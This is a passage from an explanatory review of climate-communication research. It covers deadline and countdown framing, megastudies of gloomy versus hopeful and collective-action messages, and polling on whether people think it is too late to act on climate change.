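The field test is the strongest part of the work because it recorded how 23,035 users of a news app responded to a real notification rather than an imagined one. About 25 in every 1,000 people who got the time-left version clicked on it, compared with 19 in every 1,000 for the date version. London Business School puts the relative gain at 25%. Six extra readers per thousand would be useful to an editor, since changing the wording costs nothing, but more than 97% of users ignored the notification whichever version they got. A click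 also shows only that someone wanted to know more, and a reader who has given up on the climate might click too.

The donation result looks larger but is harder to interpret. The 295 participants chose which of two charities should have a chance of receiving $100, one that protects Andean bears or one that protects leatherback sea turtles. They could not keep the money, so the study shows that wording can move a donation from turtles to bears, but not whether it would make anyone give more. The turtles' deadline was always given as a date, 2060, so participants who read that the bears would die out by 2062 could immediately see that the turtles had less time. Those who read how many years the bears had left needed to do some arithmetic to compare the two. That may account for part of the 13-point gap.

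All of these messages give an arrival date rather than an action deadline. The difference could matter a great deal, because an action deadline that feels closer may also make the task seem less feasible. Tetik and Faro could not have detected that reaction in their 2025 studies, because they measured felt time, urgency, clicks and donations but did not ask about hopelessness.

In a large field experiment on plastic pollution, an international team is working with the campaign group Break Free From Plastic to test wording about how much time is left, according to London Business School's *How LBS sustainability research influences business practice and policy*.

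### Near dates and distant dates

Rickard, Yang and Schuldt (2016), in *Here and now, there and then*, changed the interval, whereas Tetik and Faro kept it the same and changed the words. They used "departure dates", an idea researchers at the University of Hawaii published in *Nature* in 2013. A place's departure date is the point after which its climate will be unlike anything in its recorded past. It is another kind of arrival date, though the change is gradual and nobody would notice the day it passed.

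The team wrote six versions of a mock news article, which described the same damage in either New York City or Singapore, and in 2020, 2047 or 2066. The participants were 193 people in New York State and 183 in Singapore, with average ages of about 20 and 22, according to Maiella, La Malva and colleagues' 2020 review of 19 studies, *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*. Each person read one version and then rated 12 items on climate policy. Participants also reported how serious the risk seemed and whether their feelings about it were positive or negative.

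Policy support among US liberals and Singaporeans stayed much the same whatever place and date they read about. But support among US conservatives was highest after they read about New York in 2066, the version closest in place and furthest away in time, according to the University of Maine's *Study examines how perceived closeness of climate change influences opinions*. Maiella and colleagues attribute this result to liberals, but both the university's article and the original paper's highlights attribute it to conservatives.

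Rickard had thought 2020 might be the most compelling date but might also cause despair and helplessness. In University at Buffalo's *Changing the message could help communicate dangers of climate change* (2016), co-author Janet Yang drew a similar lesson from the results, saying that some dates might be "too close, too fear-inducing". If that were right, it would be a serious warning to anyone who campaigns with a countdown.

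However, the experiment does not establish this. None of its three outcomes measured helplessness, and a person can have negative feelings about a forecast without feeling helpless. Conservatives might instead have found it hard to believe that New York's climate would leave its historical range within a few years. They might also have objected less to climate policy when the problem seemed to leave time for gradual change. The sample was also small. With 193 New Yorkers divided among six articles, about 32 people read each one, and only some of them were conservative. Yang said that the study needed replication.

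Across many topics, messages about near consequences persuade people slightly better than messages about distant ones. *Disentangling the Effects of Temporal Framing on Risk Perception, Attitude, Behavioral Intention*, a meta-analysis in the journal *Communication Research*, combines 97 results from 6,808 participants. The average correlation between a nearer time frame and persuasion was 0.066, which means the average reader of the near version is more persuaded than about 55% of those who read the distant version (50% would mean no effect). The correlation was 0.10 for perceived risk, and there was no reliable effect on attitudes.

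Results from climate experiments are less consistent. Maiella and colleagues describe a study in which 333 Australians watched a presentation that portrayed climate change as either close or remote. The close version raised concern and made people more willing to cut their own emissions, but it did not make climate change feel any nearer in time. It worked by making the consequences seem more certain and more likely to reach people like the viewers. *Whose house is on fire* reports experiments on bringing climate change closer in time and to people's own social group, which also had inconsistent effects on how distant it felt.

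Culture can also change how people interpret a date. In another study that Maiella and colleagues review, American and South Korean students saw an advertisement for energy-saving light bulbs that described the effects of climate change either next summer or at the end of the century. Both groups responded similarly to the ad about next summer. When the ad described the end of the century, the Koreans felt that time was closer and more relevant to them than the Americans did, and they were more willing to use the bulbs.

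In a Canadian experiment by Soliman and colleagues, also in the review, researchers encouraged 147 young people to feel that distant environmental outcomes were imminent. This changed nothing by itself. When the researchers added information about social norms, meaning what other people do or approve of, participants intended to do more for the environment and reported having done more in the following weeks. This suggests that a near date needs such information to work. The result fits the fear-message model, since people who see others acting have more reason to think that a joint effort could succeed.

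### A certain outcome with an uncertain date

Scientists can rarely offer a single date, so they present a range. They can give a range of outcomes for a fixed year, such as warming of 1.6°C to 2.4°C by 2065, or a range of years for a fixed outcome, such as 2°C of warming between 2054 and 2083. The IPCC's 2018 projection that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 gave a range of years.

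Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015), in *When, not if*, proposed that a range of years for a fixed amount of warming would be more convincing than a range of temperatures. A reader who sees 1.6°C to 2.4°C can hope for 1.6°C, while one who sees a fixed 2°C can hope only that it comes late. In their experiment, people who saw ranges of years judged the threat more serious and were more likely to support action against it.

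Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019), in *Does ‘When’ really feel more certain than ‘If’?*, reported two further experiments, neither of which reproduced the finding. Both original authors, Ballard and Lewandowsky, took part. The team also pointed out weaknesses in the 2015 design. People who saw ranges of outcomes read an introduction of about 270 words, while those who saw ranges of years read about 120, so the second group may have had an easier text. The 2015 study also excluded 45 of 234 eligible participants for failing attention checks and had no control group.

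For the first replication, in August 2015, the team recruited 513 American adults. They varied both the format, again using the two versions, and how soon the projected changes in temperature and sea level would come. Some participants read projections for around 2035, and others read projections of larger changes in the 2060s and 2070s. Participants rated on nine-point scales how certain they were that each projection would come true and how much it concerned them. Neither the format nor the date made a significant difference.

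A result like that can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one. The team therefore calculated Bayes factors, which express how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For concern, the data were about 43 times likelier if format and timing had no effect than if they had one, which is strong evidence of no effect. For certainty, they were only 2.7 times likelier, which is weak evidence.

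The nearer projections also described smaller changes, so the comparison between near and distant dates did not isolate the effect of timing. Sea level was projected to rise 4 to 9 inches by 2035, or 14 to 27 inches by 2072. Scientists and campaigners face the same trade-off, since the climate changes less in 15 years than in 50. Moving the date closer did not produce more concern overall, and may not have made up for the smaller harm.

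The second replication used five invented diseases instead of climate change. The team published its analysis plan in advance and analysed the answers of 214 people. Some read forecasts with a range of outcomes, such as that between 9 and 14 in every 100 adults in Africa would have "Laerosis" by 2027. Others read forecasts with a range of years, such as that the figure would reach 12 in 100 between 2025 and 2030. Average concern was 5.73 out of 9 with a range of outcomes and 5.78 with a range of years. The data were about 11 times more likely if the format made no difference than if it did.

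Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues concluded that communicators can use either format, since the range of years does no harm. This is mildly good news for anyone who wants to be honest about uncertain dates. But none of the three experiments compared a range of years with one exact year, so they did not test a campaigner's choice between "by 2030" and "some time between 2030 and 2052". In the threshold games, groups cooperated far better when they knew the exact amount they had to raise. Experiments still need to test whether newspaper readers also respond better to an exact year, and how much trust they lose if that year is wrong.

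### Measuring doomism

Among the experiments on dates, Kohl and Stenhouse's questions about efficacy come closest to measuring fatalism. A University of British Columbia team set out to measure doomism itself in *Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024), but varied metaphors rather than dates. Americans who accepted that climate change exists read a short article that called it a cliff edge, a minefield or simply an issue. Some versions of the two metaphors described people acting ("we are driving the earth towards it", "we will leverage scientific expertise"), and others left human actors out. The team recruited 1,542 people and analysed the answers of the 1,201 who passed its checks.

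Participants then rated, on six-point scales, how urgent action was, how likely the United States was to avoid the worst-case scenario, and how much their own actions could help. The team classed people as doomist if they gave a high score for urgency and a low one for either of the other questions. Almost everyone (96%) rated urgency high, but 58% doubted that the country would avoid the worst, and 51% thought their own actions would help little.

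Both metaphors, including the cliff edge, made participants more optimistic about avoiding the worst than the plain version did, but only when the text showed people acting. If talk of cliffs caused fatalism, we would expect the opposite. Neither metaphor made the problem seem less urgent or changed how much people thought they could achieve individually.

This definition of doomism covers more than the belief that it is too late. It also includes the view that governments could still solve the problem but one person's recycling will not help, and the expectation that the United States will fail through lack of effort. The result is therefore better evidence about pessimism than about fatalism. Still, a single alarming image did not push people towards giving up, and it seemed to help when the text also described a response.

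*A bleak future approaching* describes an experiment that combined fearful or hopeful messages with near or distant time frames. The effects of fear and hope depended on how near the problem was. The same deadline could therefore work well in one article and badly in another, so an average effect for deadlines in general may not be very informative.

### Clocks, repetition and expired dates

No known experiment has tested a visible climate countdown clock. The closest evidence is Tetik and Faro's finding about the sense of counting down, but their participants got that sense from a few static printed words. The Union Square clock runs continuously, and the same commuters see it every day. They might feel more pressure each year, or they might stop noticing the clock within a week.

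Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could show one group a running clock, another the sentence "the carbon budget runs out in July 2029", and a third the same carbon budget information without a date. Half of the first group could also see the Climate Clock's lifelines, to test whether those figures prevent discouragement, as the makers hope. The important questions afterwards would be whether people think action can still help and what they believe will happen when the clock reaches zero.

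In the experiments on dates, people generally saw the message once and answered questions immediately. This design works well for isolating the immediate effect of a few words, but is much less informative about a slogan that people heard for years from newspapers, politicians and their own children. By 2021, many people in Kohl and Stenhouse's control group must have already come across the 12-year claim, so the study measured the effect of reading one more article. If the slogan had already inspired or discouraged people, both groups would already have shown that effect, and comparing them would have missed it.

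An average can also hide an opposite effect in a minority of readers. If a deadline article raised belief in the value of action by 3 points among 90% of readers and lowered it by 10 points among the other 10%, the average would rise by 1.7 points (2.7 minus 1.0). Researchers would report an increase, even though one reader in ten had become much more fatalistic. To detect this, they would need a large sample and a good guess about who those readers are, such as people who were already anxious or already doubted that governments would act.

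These experiments contain even less evidence about trust. The closest measure is Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues' question about how certain people were that a projection would come true. Certainty did not differ significantly between participants who saw dates around 2035 and those who saw dates in the 2060s and 2070s. The question measured belief in a forecast before its date, when nobody can check it. Tetik and Faro's drought notification named 2030, so readers who still remember it in 2031 could compare the forecast with what happened.

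## Large comparisons of gloomy, hopeful and practical messages

The experiments on dates each compared a few versions of one message. Psychologists have also run larger experiments, called megastudies, which test many different messages on thousands of people and ask everyone the same questions. The megastudies described here did not compare a climate deadline with the same message without one, so they provide less evidence about dates than Kohl and Stenhouse or Tetik and Faro do. But they show how frightening messages perform compared with hopeful or practical ones. Several also measured whether people would do tedious work, write to a politician or donate money.

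### Gloom in 63 countries

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these comparisons, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. Behavioural scientists had proposed 36 messages, and the team tested 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations* instead.

One of the 11 was deliberately gloomy. Participants rated feelings such as hope, anxiety, fear and helplessness about climate change before and after reading a text with pictures. It said that climate change was happening faster and would have a greater impact than scientists had thought. Anyone who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas was told that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", even within a young adult's lifetime. The message described consequences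 and included nothing like the Climate Clock's lifelines to show what people could do.

The team then measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, including carbon taxes, on scales from 0 to 100. They said whether they would share a tip on social media saying that eating no meat or dairy at two of three daily meals could cut food-related emissions by 60%. Finally, they had a chance to plant trees.

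The tree task was deliberately dull. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, such as 47. For each page they finished, the team paid for a real tree, up to eight. Participants could stop at any time without penalty, so the number of pages measures how much effort they were willing to make for the environment. The project planted 333,333 trees.

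| Outcome | Gloomy message, compared with the control | Most effective message |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear change | Bringing the effects closer to home (+2.3%) |
| Support for climate policies | No clear change | Writing a letter to a child who will read it as an adult (+2.6%) |
| Willingness to share the tip | +12.1% | The gloomy message |
| Trees planted | Fewer | None beat the control |

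The gain in sharing was by far the largest effect in the study. The result excludes the third of participants who did not use social media and measures what people said they would share. Still, people who had just read something frightening became more willing to share a practical tip about food.

Four of the messages, including the gloomy one, led people to plant fewer trees than the control group, which read a page of Dickens. Completion rates give a rough idea of the size of the effect. In the control group, 53.1% of people finished all eight pages, compared with 50.7% of the whole sample, which implies about 50.5% of those who saw one of the 11 messages. On average, a message stopped roughly one person in forty from finishing. The four that clearly reduced planting probably had somewhat larger effects, since others made little difference.

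### Tired or discouraged?

Members of the team wrote in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action* that gloomy messages can make people feel helpless and discourage them from acting individually, but can also motivate them to spread the word. In their view, both sides of an old argument were right. The journalist David Wallace-Wells, whose 2019 book *The Uninhabitable Earth* they call the archetypal portrait of climate doom, had chosen a style that spreads. Michael Mann, who had defended the 12-year figure but warns against doomerism, was right that this style can demoralize people.

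The evidence is stronger for the first half of that verdict than for the second. People did less work after the gloomy message, but the experiment doesn't show that they had come to think work was useless. Nobody asked them whether it was too late to act. The gloomy group did rate their helplessness, but that is not the same as fatalism.

Impatience may also explain why some messages reduced planting. Those messages took the longest to get through, while the control group had to spend only ten seconds on its passage. Participants had signed up for a survey of about 15 minutes, and those who had already spent several minutes reading and writing may have had less patience left for columns of numbers. Despair is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because two of the four messages that reduced planting weren't gloomy. One invited people to join their fellow citizens in cutting emissions, and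 the other asked them to write a letter to a child describing what they were doing to protect the planet.

When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each person spent on the message, five of the 11 messages increased tree planting, although some others still reduced it. The adjustment only partly solves the problem, because people choose how long to spend on a survey. More conscientious people may both read slowly and plant more trees, so comparing people who took the same time can introduce a new bias. A control group that spent as long on something unrelated would have been a better test, and a later megastudy included one.

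### Different effects on liberals and conservatives

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, reanalyzes the data by dividing 51,224 participants from 60 countries into a more liberal and a more conservative half within each country. In the control group, conservatives believed less strongly in climate change (74 out of 100, against 81 for liberals) and were slightly less supportive of climate policy (67 against 71). Yet they planted just as many trees, an average of 5.1 against 5.0.

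The gloomy message reduced tree planting among both liberals and conservatives. It also lowered conservatives' support for climate policy, but not liberals'. The message had seemed to have no effect on policy support when results were averaged across everyone. Asayama and colleagues had predicted a similar split over deadlines, which they expected to appeal to people who were already worried and put others off.

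Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated how strongly each participant had believed in climate change beforehand. Among those below about 65 out of 100, the gloomy message reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Yet it made even people who mostly disbelieved in climate change more willing to share the food tip.

Three messages increased belief and policy support among both liberals and conservatives. One described successful campaigns, such as the effort to restore the ozone layer, and told readers there was still time to act. Another was the letter to a child. The third came closest to a deadline. Participants imagined themselves in 2030, then eight years away, when "it will be clear whether keeping climate change under 2°C is still possible", and wrote to their present selves about what they wished they had done.

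This is encouraging for people who want to use dates, because the message worked even though it included a year by which the world's success or failure would be obvious. But the exercise also explained what causes warming, described a dangerous future and asked people to write roughly 100 words, so the date may have contributed nothing. The exercise also didn't increase effort, since liberals who wrote the letter planted about as many trees as the control group and conservatives planted fewer.

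Conservatives planted fewer trees after eight of the 11 messages, and liberals did after four. Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues suggest that conservatives may plant trees for reasons unrelated to climate, such as preserving nature, and become less keen when someone presents it as a climate solution. The control group also heard that trees help fight climate change, but without several minutes of persuasion first.

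*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared a calm message with a more alarming one. Some of the experiment's 10,527 participants read that scientists agree humans are changing the climate. Others also read that scientists agree climate change is a crisis. The first message corrected many misperceptions about what scientists think and slightly increased belief and worry, though it did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the crisis statement made the message neither more nor less effective. A precise deadline could still have a larger effect, because "crisis" is vaguer than "12 years" and most readers must have seen the word many times by then.

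### Messages about acting together

The school strikers wanted to put pressure on governments, which has little to do with planting trees one page at a time. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured mainly political and collective action. Most messages took four or five minutes, and the control group watched a five-minute video on tying knots, which largely removes the problem of unequal time.

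Participants could then take several actions for the climate, which the researchers grouped into public awareness (signing up for newsletters, sharing a United Nations video, promising to talk about climate change or join a march), politics (signing a petition, writing to a representative, promising to support climate-friendly candidates) and money (donating, or promising to leave a bank that funds fossil fuels). Some of the actions were promises, but the team delivered the letters and paid out the donations.

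The most consistently effective message combined collective efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. In a quiz-like format, participants answered questions such as whether sharing a video can help fight climate change, then learned that 80% of Americans favour climate-friendly action, although many people assume only 60% do. They also read that marches and donations work, and that the Sunrise Movement, a youth campaign, had helped to advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. They then recalled or imagined making a friend through climate action, before reading that activism makes people happier and builds friendships.

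This raised public awareness activity by 10 percentage points, political and financial activity by 6 each, and promises to fly less or eat less beef by 5. In follow-up experiments, the parts about efficacy and positive emotions each worked less well alone than together. The finding fits Witte's model of fear messages, extended from individuals to groups.

One reason for caution is that the quiz explained the value of sharing videos, writing to officials, donating and marching, and the survey then measured its effect by offering participants a chance to do those same four things. A message that praised other forms of activism might have scored lower without being any less inspiring. But real campaigns also explain why an action works just before asking people to take it.

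### Guilt, anger and fear

The guilt message told Americans that they were historically responsible for a large share of emissions and had an obligation to cut them. It did no better than the control material about knots on any of the combined measures. A message about anger increased public awareness activity by 6 points and political activity by 4. It told participants that 57% of Americans were angry about their country's inaction, that the number was growing in both parties, and that cities were responding to public pressure. An apparent 3-point rise in financial activity was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

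Anger and guilt are both unpleasant, so unpleasantness does not determine whether a message works. The anger message also showed people that many others wanted the same thing and that protest had achieved something, while the guilt message was mostly about their obligations.

Frightening messages could also work when they offered a way to respond. One warned of rising seas, stronger hurricanes, failing food supplies and heat waves, and said that children and the poor would suffer most, but also offered possible solutions. It raised public awareness activity by 6 points and political and financial activity by 4 points each. The purity message, one of the best overall, described America's national parks as sacred and asked readers how sinful it would be to lose them. It urged people to fight pollution "before it is too late", a deadline without a date. Participants who read it gave 55% of the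 money they could have donated, compared with 48% in the control group. It also increased financial activity among Republicans, on whom most of the messages had little effect.

The supplement to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions* reports results for each action. The table compares a quick action, sharing the video, with a slower one, writing to a representative. It shows changes in the odds, the number of people who act for each person who does not. In the control group, 41% wrote a letter. A 27% rise in the odds would take that to about 47%, and an 18% fall would take it to about 37%.

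| Message | Odds of sharing a video | Odds of writing to a representative |
|---|---|---|
| Collective efficacy and emotional rewards | +70% | No clear change |
| Letter to a child in the future | +46% | −18% |
| Purity of America's nature | +41% | No clear change |
| Growing anger at inaction | +33% | No clear change |
| Threat, injustice and possible solutions | +31% | +20% |
| Patriotism and the American way of life | +23% | +27% |
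| Guilt about past emissions | No clear change | −14% |

The two columns rank the messages in quite different orders, so sharing is not a good guide to effort. The overall winner increased sharing the most but made no clear difference to letters, while the patriotic message increased letters the most and sharing comparatively little. The letter to a child moved sharing and letters in opposite directions, as the gloomy message had done with sharing and tree planting in the 63-country study.

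Tiredness may again partly explain that last case, because people who have just written one letter may not feel like writing another. But the patriotic message also included at least two minutes of writing, and it increased letter writing. These comparisons were exploratory, and with so many of them, a few will look significant by chance. The general mismatch between the columns is more reliable than any single row.

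Dropout rates also differed between groups. About 39% of people who started in the control group never completed the questions about action, compared with about 27% of those who saw the collective efficacy message. The comparison could be misleading if the people who left differed from those who stayed. Stricter calculations that allow for this still supported the collective efficacy and purity results, but some of the smaller effects were no longer significant.

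### How long the effects lasted

Goldwert and colleagues contacted everyone again two weeks later and found no difference between any message and the control. However, only about a quarter of the participants replied, 8,161 people spread over 18 groups, so the follow-up could easily have missed smaller effects. According to calculations in the supplement, it had about a 60% chance of detecting the strongest message's effect if half of it had survived, and about a 6% chance, barely above the false-positive rate, if less than a tenth had survived. The follow-up therefore makes it unlikely that the effects stayed at full strength, but it doesn't show whether they had faded or disappeared.

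### Small effects, even for hope

Large effects are rare in this field. Jan Voelkel and colleagues (2026) tested the ten climate messages that researchers cite most on 13,544 Americans. Where the messages shifted attitudes, it was by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they did not increase donations. This is sobering because academics had based theories and advice to campaigners on these messages. Still, a cheap message that moves opinion by 2 points may be worth sending to millions of people.

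Hopeful messages do not do much better on their own. In a meta-analysis, their average effect was d = 0.08, where d is the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. This means the average person who saw a hopeful message scored higher than about 53% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The collective efficacy message had a d of 0.30 for public awareness, or about 62%. A campaigner who replaces a frightening deadline with general optimism should therefore not expect much. Telling people what a group can do, and why they might enjoy doing it, seems to add more.

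Exercises in thinking about the future have a better but mixed record. Sinclair and colleagues (2025) found them promising for motivating Americans to act, which is consistent with the 63-country study in which letters raised policy support. But in 2026 researchers who gave people AI-written letters from the future found no effect, possibly because participants in the 63-country study wrote the letters themselves and so had to think about their own lives and choices. If so, a campaign that tells people about 2030 may achieve less than one that gets them to imagine it.

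### Judging a slogan by its reach

In the megastudies, gloomy text made people more willing to share climate information but had no average effect on policy support, and people who read it put less effort into climate action. This is a reason to doubt that the "12 years" message worked just because it spread very widely.

A message can get more people to post about the climate and still reduce how much gets done. This is easy to miss because people who post also tend to act. In every group of the 63-country study, people who were willing to share planted more trees than those who were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of 100 people share a post and plant six trees each, while the other half plant four each, for a total of 500 trees. After a gloomy message, 60 people share and plant an average of 5.5 trees each, while the other 40 plant an average of 3.5. There are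 more sharers, and they still plant more than the rest, but the total falls to 470.

Reach still matters, because a slogan's total effect on action is the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each. A message that persuades one reader in 100 and reaches a million people produces 10,000 new supporters, twice as many as one that persuades five in 100 and reaches 100,000. But if the average effect is negative, wider reach does more harm. Counts of headlines and shares measure reach, not whether the average effect is positive or negative.

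The experiments may also underestimate the effects of sharing. Each participant answered alone, so researchers could not see whether a shared post led friends to act, for example by joining a march. A slogan that slightly discourages its average reader could still do good if it helps a few thousand committed people find one another and organize. The experiments also did not measure whether people would share the gloomy text itself, because the post they were asked about sharing gave advice on meat and dairy.

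Expert judgement is not much help in predicting whether a message will motivate or discourage people. In a related study, researchers asked academics and members of the public to predict how the messages in the 63-country experiment would affect Americans. The academics predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did. But in predicting the effect on tree planting, neither group did better than simple rules, such as assuming that no message would have any effect. Critics who expected deadlines to discourage people and supporters who expected deadlines to mobilize them were making the same sort of forecast.

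## Who says it is too late, and how many people agree

Critics of climate deadlines feared that people would conclude it was already too late. A few prominent writers and environmentalists say it is, though they don't all mean the same thing. Pollsters have repeatedly asked the public whether it is too late.

### The case that it is too late

Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability at the University of Cumbria in England, made one of the most widely read versions of this case. In *Deep Adaptation*, Bendell (2018) reviewed climate research, concluded that a near-term collapse of society was "inevitable", and invited readers to reconsider their work and lives. By collapse he means an uneven end to the ways industrial consumer societies provide food, shelter, security, identity and meaning, according to World Literature Today's *Deep Adaptation, Climate Chaos, and Radical Hope*. The same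 article says people have downloaded the paper more than a million times. A 2021 book he edited with the philosopher Rupert Read describes the breakdown less definitely, as "potential, probable or inevitable".

In the 2020 revision, Bendell wrote that the paper had led hundreds of thousands of people to rethink their lives and had started a movement. He first published the paper in July 2018, about ten weeks before the IPCC's report, so the "12 years" headlines can't have inspired it, though they may have helped it find readers.

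David Suzuki, a Canadian scientist and broadcaster, said something similar in July 2025, when he told the news site iPolitics that humanity had lost its fight against climate change. "I've never said this before to the media, but it's too late," he said, as quoted in Stringer-Holden's *No, David Suzuki hasn’t given up on the climate fight* (2025). He added that he had not entirely given up, and advised environmentalists to spend less effort trying to force change through the law, politics and the economy, and more on community action.

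Suzuki was more specific in Ricochet's *David Suzuki refuses to give young people hopium about the future*. He thinks it is too late to save most living species or to stop the world from heating further, since people are still emitting greenhouse gases. His main evidence is that humanity has crossed seven planetary boundaries, which are scientists' estimates of how far people can safely disturb natural systems such as the climate and fresh water. In a later interview, which the Western Standard reported, he wrongly equated these boundaries with tipping points. Crossing a boundary raises the risk of abrupt change, but scientists don't define it as a point of no return.

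Neither man is strictly a fatalist, because both think people can still do something useful, such as preparing for collapse or strengthening their neighbourhoods. They have mostly given up on preventing severe damage through ordinary politics. Headlines omit this distinction. The *Western Standard*, a conservative outlet, presented Suzuki's remarks as an admission that environmentalists had "lost, big time". Greenpeace acknowledged in *From frustration to action* that some people were relieved to hear someone of Suzuki's stature say the system wasn't working, but it worried that his finality would push others into hopelessness and inaction.

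### Why Mann and Ritchie object

The climatologist Michael Mann strongly criticizes the belief that it is too late. He accepts a deadline for cutting emissions but rejects the idea that missing it would determine the whole outcome.

Some scientists have linked the "Great Dying", a mass extinction about 250 million years ago, to a huge release of methane from the ocean. Some doomers think thawing Arctic permafrost is starting a similar process, and that enough methane has already escaped to make extinction-level warming unavoidable. In Harvard Gazette's *Forget doomers, warming can be stopped, top climate scientist says* (2024), Mann replies that this view fits neither the latest understanding of the ancient extinction nor the evidence about methane today.

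Mann also told the University of Pennsylvania that doomism puts the people who would be most engaged "on the sidelines", and that some "bad actors" would happily encourage it for that reason. In *Action on climate change faces new threat*, an extract from a book he co-wrote in 2025, he treats doomers as an obstacle to action alongside the better-known problem, denial.

Hannah Ritchie, a Scottish data scientist, makes a similar case in *Don't Let Climate Fatalism Become a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. She writes that many people believe 5°C or 6°C of warming is already locked in, whereas the policies countries already have would lead to about 2.5°C to 3°C by 2100. That would still be very damaging, but there is a great deal left to prevent, and people who think 6°C is certain have no reason to try.

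Despite these figures, people who say it is too late are right if they mean the 1.5°C limit, which the UN now expects the world to pass. Emissions cuts can still reduce the damage, so it is wrong to say it is too late for that. Much of the public argument and some opinion polls mix up these two claims.

Ritchie also blames campaigners in *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change*, describing how Roger Hallam, a founder of Extinction Rebellion, told young people to give up hope of things changing. Rupert Read, a spokesperson for the group and Bendell's co-editor, told schoolchildren they had to ask what they would do "if you grow up". Ritchie calls this kind of message cruel, wrong and ineffective. An academic commentary, *I have no future*, likewise argues that doomism causes despair, which undermines action and harms mental health.

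Mann and Ritchie have strong scientific evidence that it is not too late to limit warming. Their separate claim that believing it is too late demobilizes people depends on how many people hold that belief and what they do about it.

### "Too late to do anything"

The longest series of polls on this question is *Climate Change in the American Mind*, a regular survey by Yale and George Mason universities. Participants say how strongly they agree that "it's already too late to do anything about global warming". The Yale Program on Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind, November 2019* (2019) gives the results from 2013 to 2019. Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2022) recorded the highest level of agreement, 17%, in April 2022. The same team reported 14% for December 2022 and 13% for spring 2023. The most recent result, from Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues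 (2025), is 16%.

| Survey | Agree it is too late | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | 14% | 62% |
| December 2018 | 14% | 66% |
| April 2019 | 12% | 64% |
| November 2019 | 12% | 66% |
| April 2022 | 17% | 61% |
| December 2022 | 14% | 61% |
| April 2023 | 13% | 66% |
| May 2025 | 16% | 60% |

Most of those who agree do so only "somewhat". In May 2025, 3% agreed strongly, 35% strongly disagreed and 18% said they didn't know. Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues (2026) report no result for this question in their April 2026 survey, so the May 2025 figures are the latest.

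Even 16% may overstate how many Americans are doomers in Mann's sense. The researchers asked everyone the question, including the 28% who think natural changes cause most of the warming. Someone with that view could easily agree that people can't do anything about warming and feel none of the despair that worries Mann and Ritchie.

### "Too late to avoid the worst effects"

The polling company YouGov asks Americans which of several statements about climate change comes closest to their view. In April 2022, 12% chose the statement that it was already too late to avoid the worst effects, and in December 2025, 9% did. In the later poll, 40% thought the world could still avoid the worst effects but only with drastic changes, 17% thought the steps already under way would be enough, and 9% thought no steps were needed.

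YouGov's numbers are lower than Yale's, which is odd, because anyone who thinks it is too late to do *anything* should also think it is too late to avoid the worst. In April 2022, when both surveys were running, 17% agreed with the first statement, which was Yale's, and only 12% chose the second, which was YouGov's.

The question format probably explains much of the gap. Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement when they have no firm opinion, but YouGov's participants had to choose "too late" over several alternatives. Sceptics could also choose the statement that no steps were needed, which Yale's question didn't offer. The two organizations also recruit participants differently. A five-point difference between two polls can come entirely from how the pollsters asked.

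### Doomed, hopeless or badly governed

Articles about climate despair cite much larger numbers, but these come from questions about how bad the future will be or how governments will behave.

| What people agreed with | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It is too late to avoid the worst effects | Americans, December 2025 | 9% |
| Climate action no longer matters | Canadians, August–September 2025 | 11–12% |
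| It is too late to do anything | Americans, May 2025 | 16% |
| It is too late to fix climate change | Under-35s in 27 countries, early 2021 | 20% |
| Humanity is doomed | People aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 2021 | 56% |
| Countries will not do enough | US Democrats, March 2026 | 69% |

The most famous of these figures, 56%, comes from a survey by Caroline Hickman and colleagues of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, a thousand in each of ten countries including the UK, the US, the Philippines and Nigeria. They asked, "Does climate change make you think that", followed by a list of possible thoughts. 56% said yes to "humanity is doomed", and about three-quarters said yes to "the future is frightening".

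All six thoughts were negative, so respondents couldn't say that climate change also made them think people could solve the problem. Ritchie cautions that people interpret "doomed" differently and may answer quickly, though she believes many young people do mean it. The more basic problem with using the question to measure fatalism is that it doesn't mention action, and a teenager can think humanity is doomed on its present course and still join a strike to change it.

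YouGov's results show how common such combinations are. In April 2022, 31% of Americans thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction, while 12% thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects. At least 19% therefore thought extinction was likely without saying it was too late. Similarly, in the Yale and George Mason survey from May 2025, 34% of people felt at least moderately hopeless about global warming and 16% thought it was too late to do anything, so more than half of those who felt hopeless did not say it was too late to act.

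The 69% figure is the share of Democrats and people who lean towards them who said in 2026 that countries, including the US, would not collectively do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change, up from 51% in 2022. About six in ten of all Americans said the same in 2026. The 2026 figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,524 adults, reported in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026).

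That is a forecast of what governments will choose to do, which is close to the opposite of saying they have no choice left. In the same survey, 87% of Democrats said the federal government was doing too little about climate change, a complaint that makes little sense if more effort would be useless. Among Democrats who thought climate change was already doing at least some harm in the country, 80% said the federal government could do a lot to reduce its effects.

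### Are young people more fatalistic?

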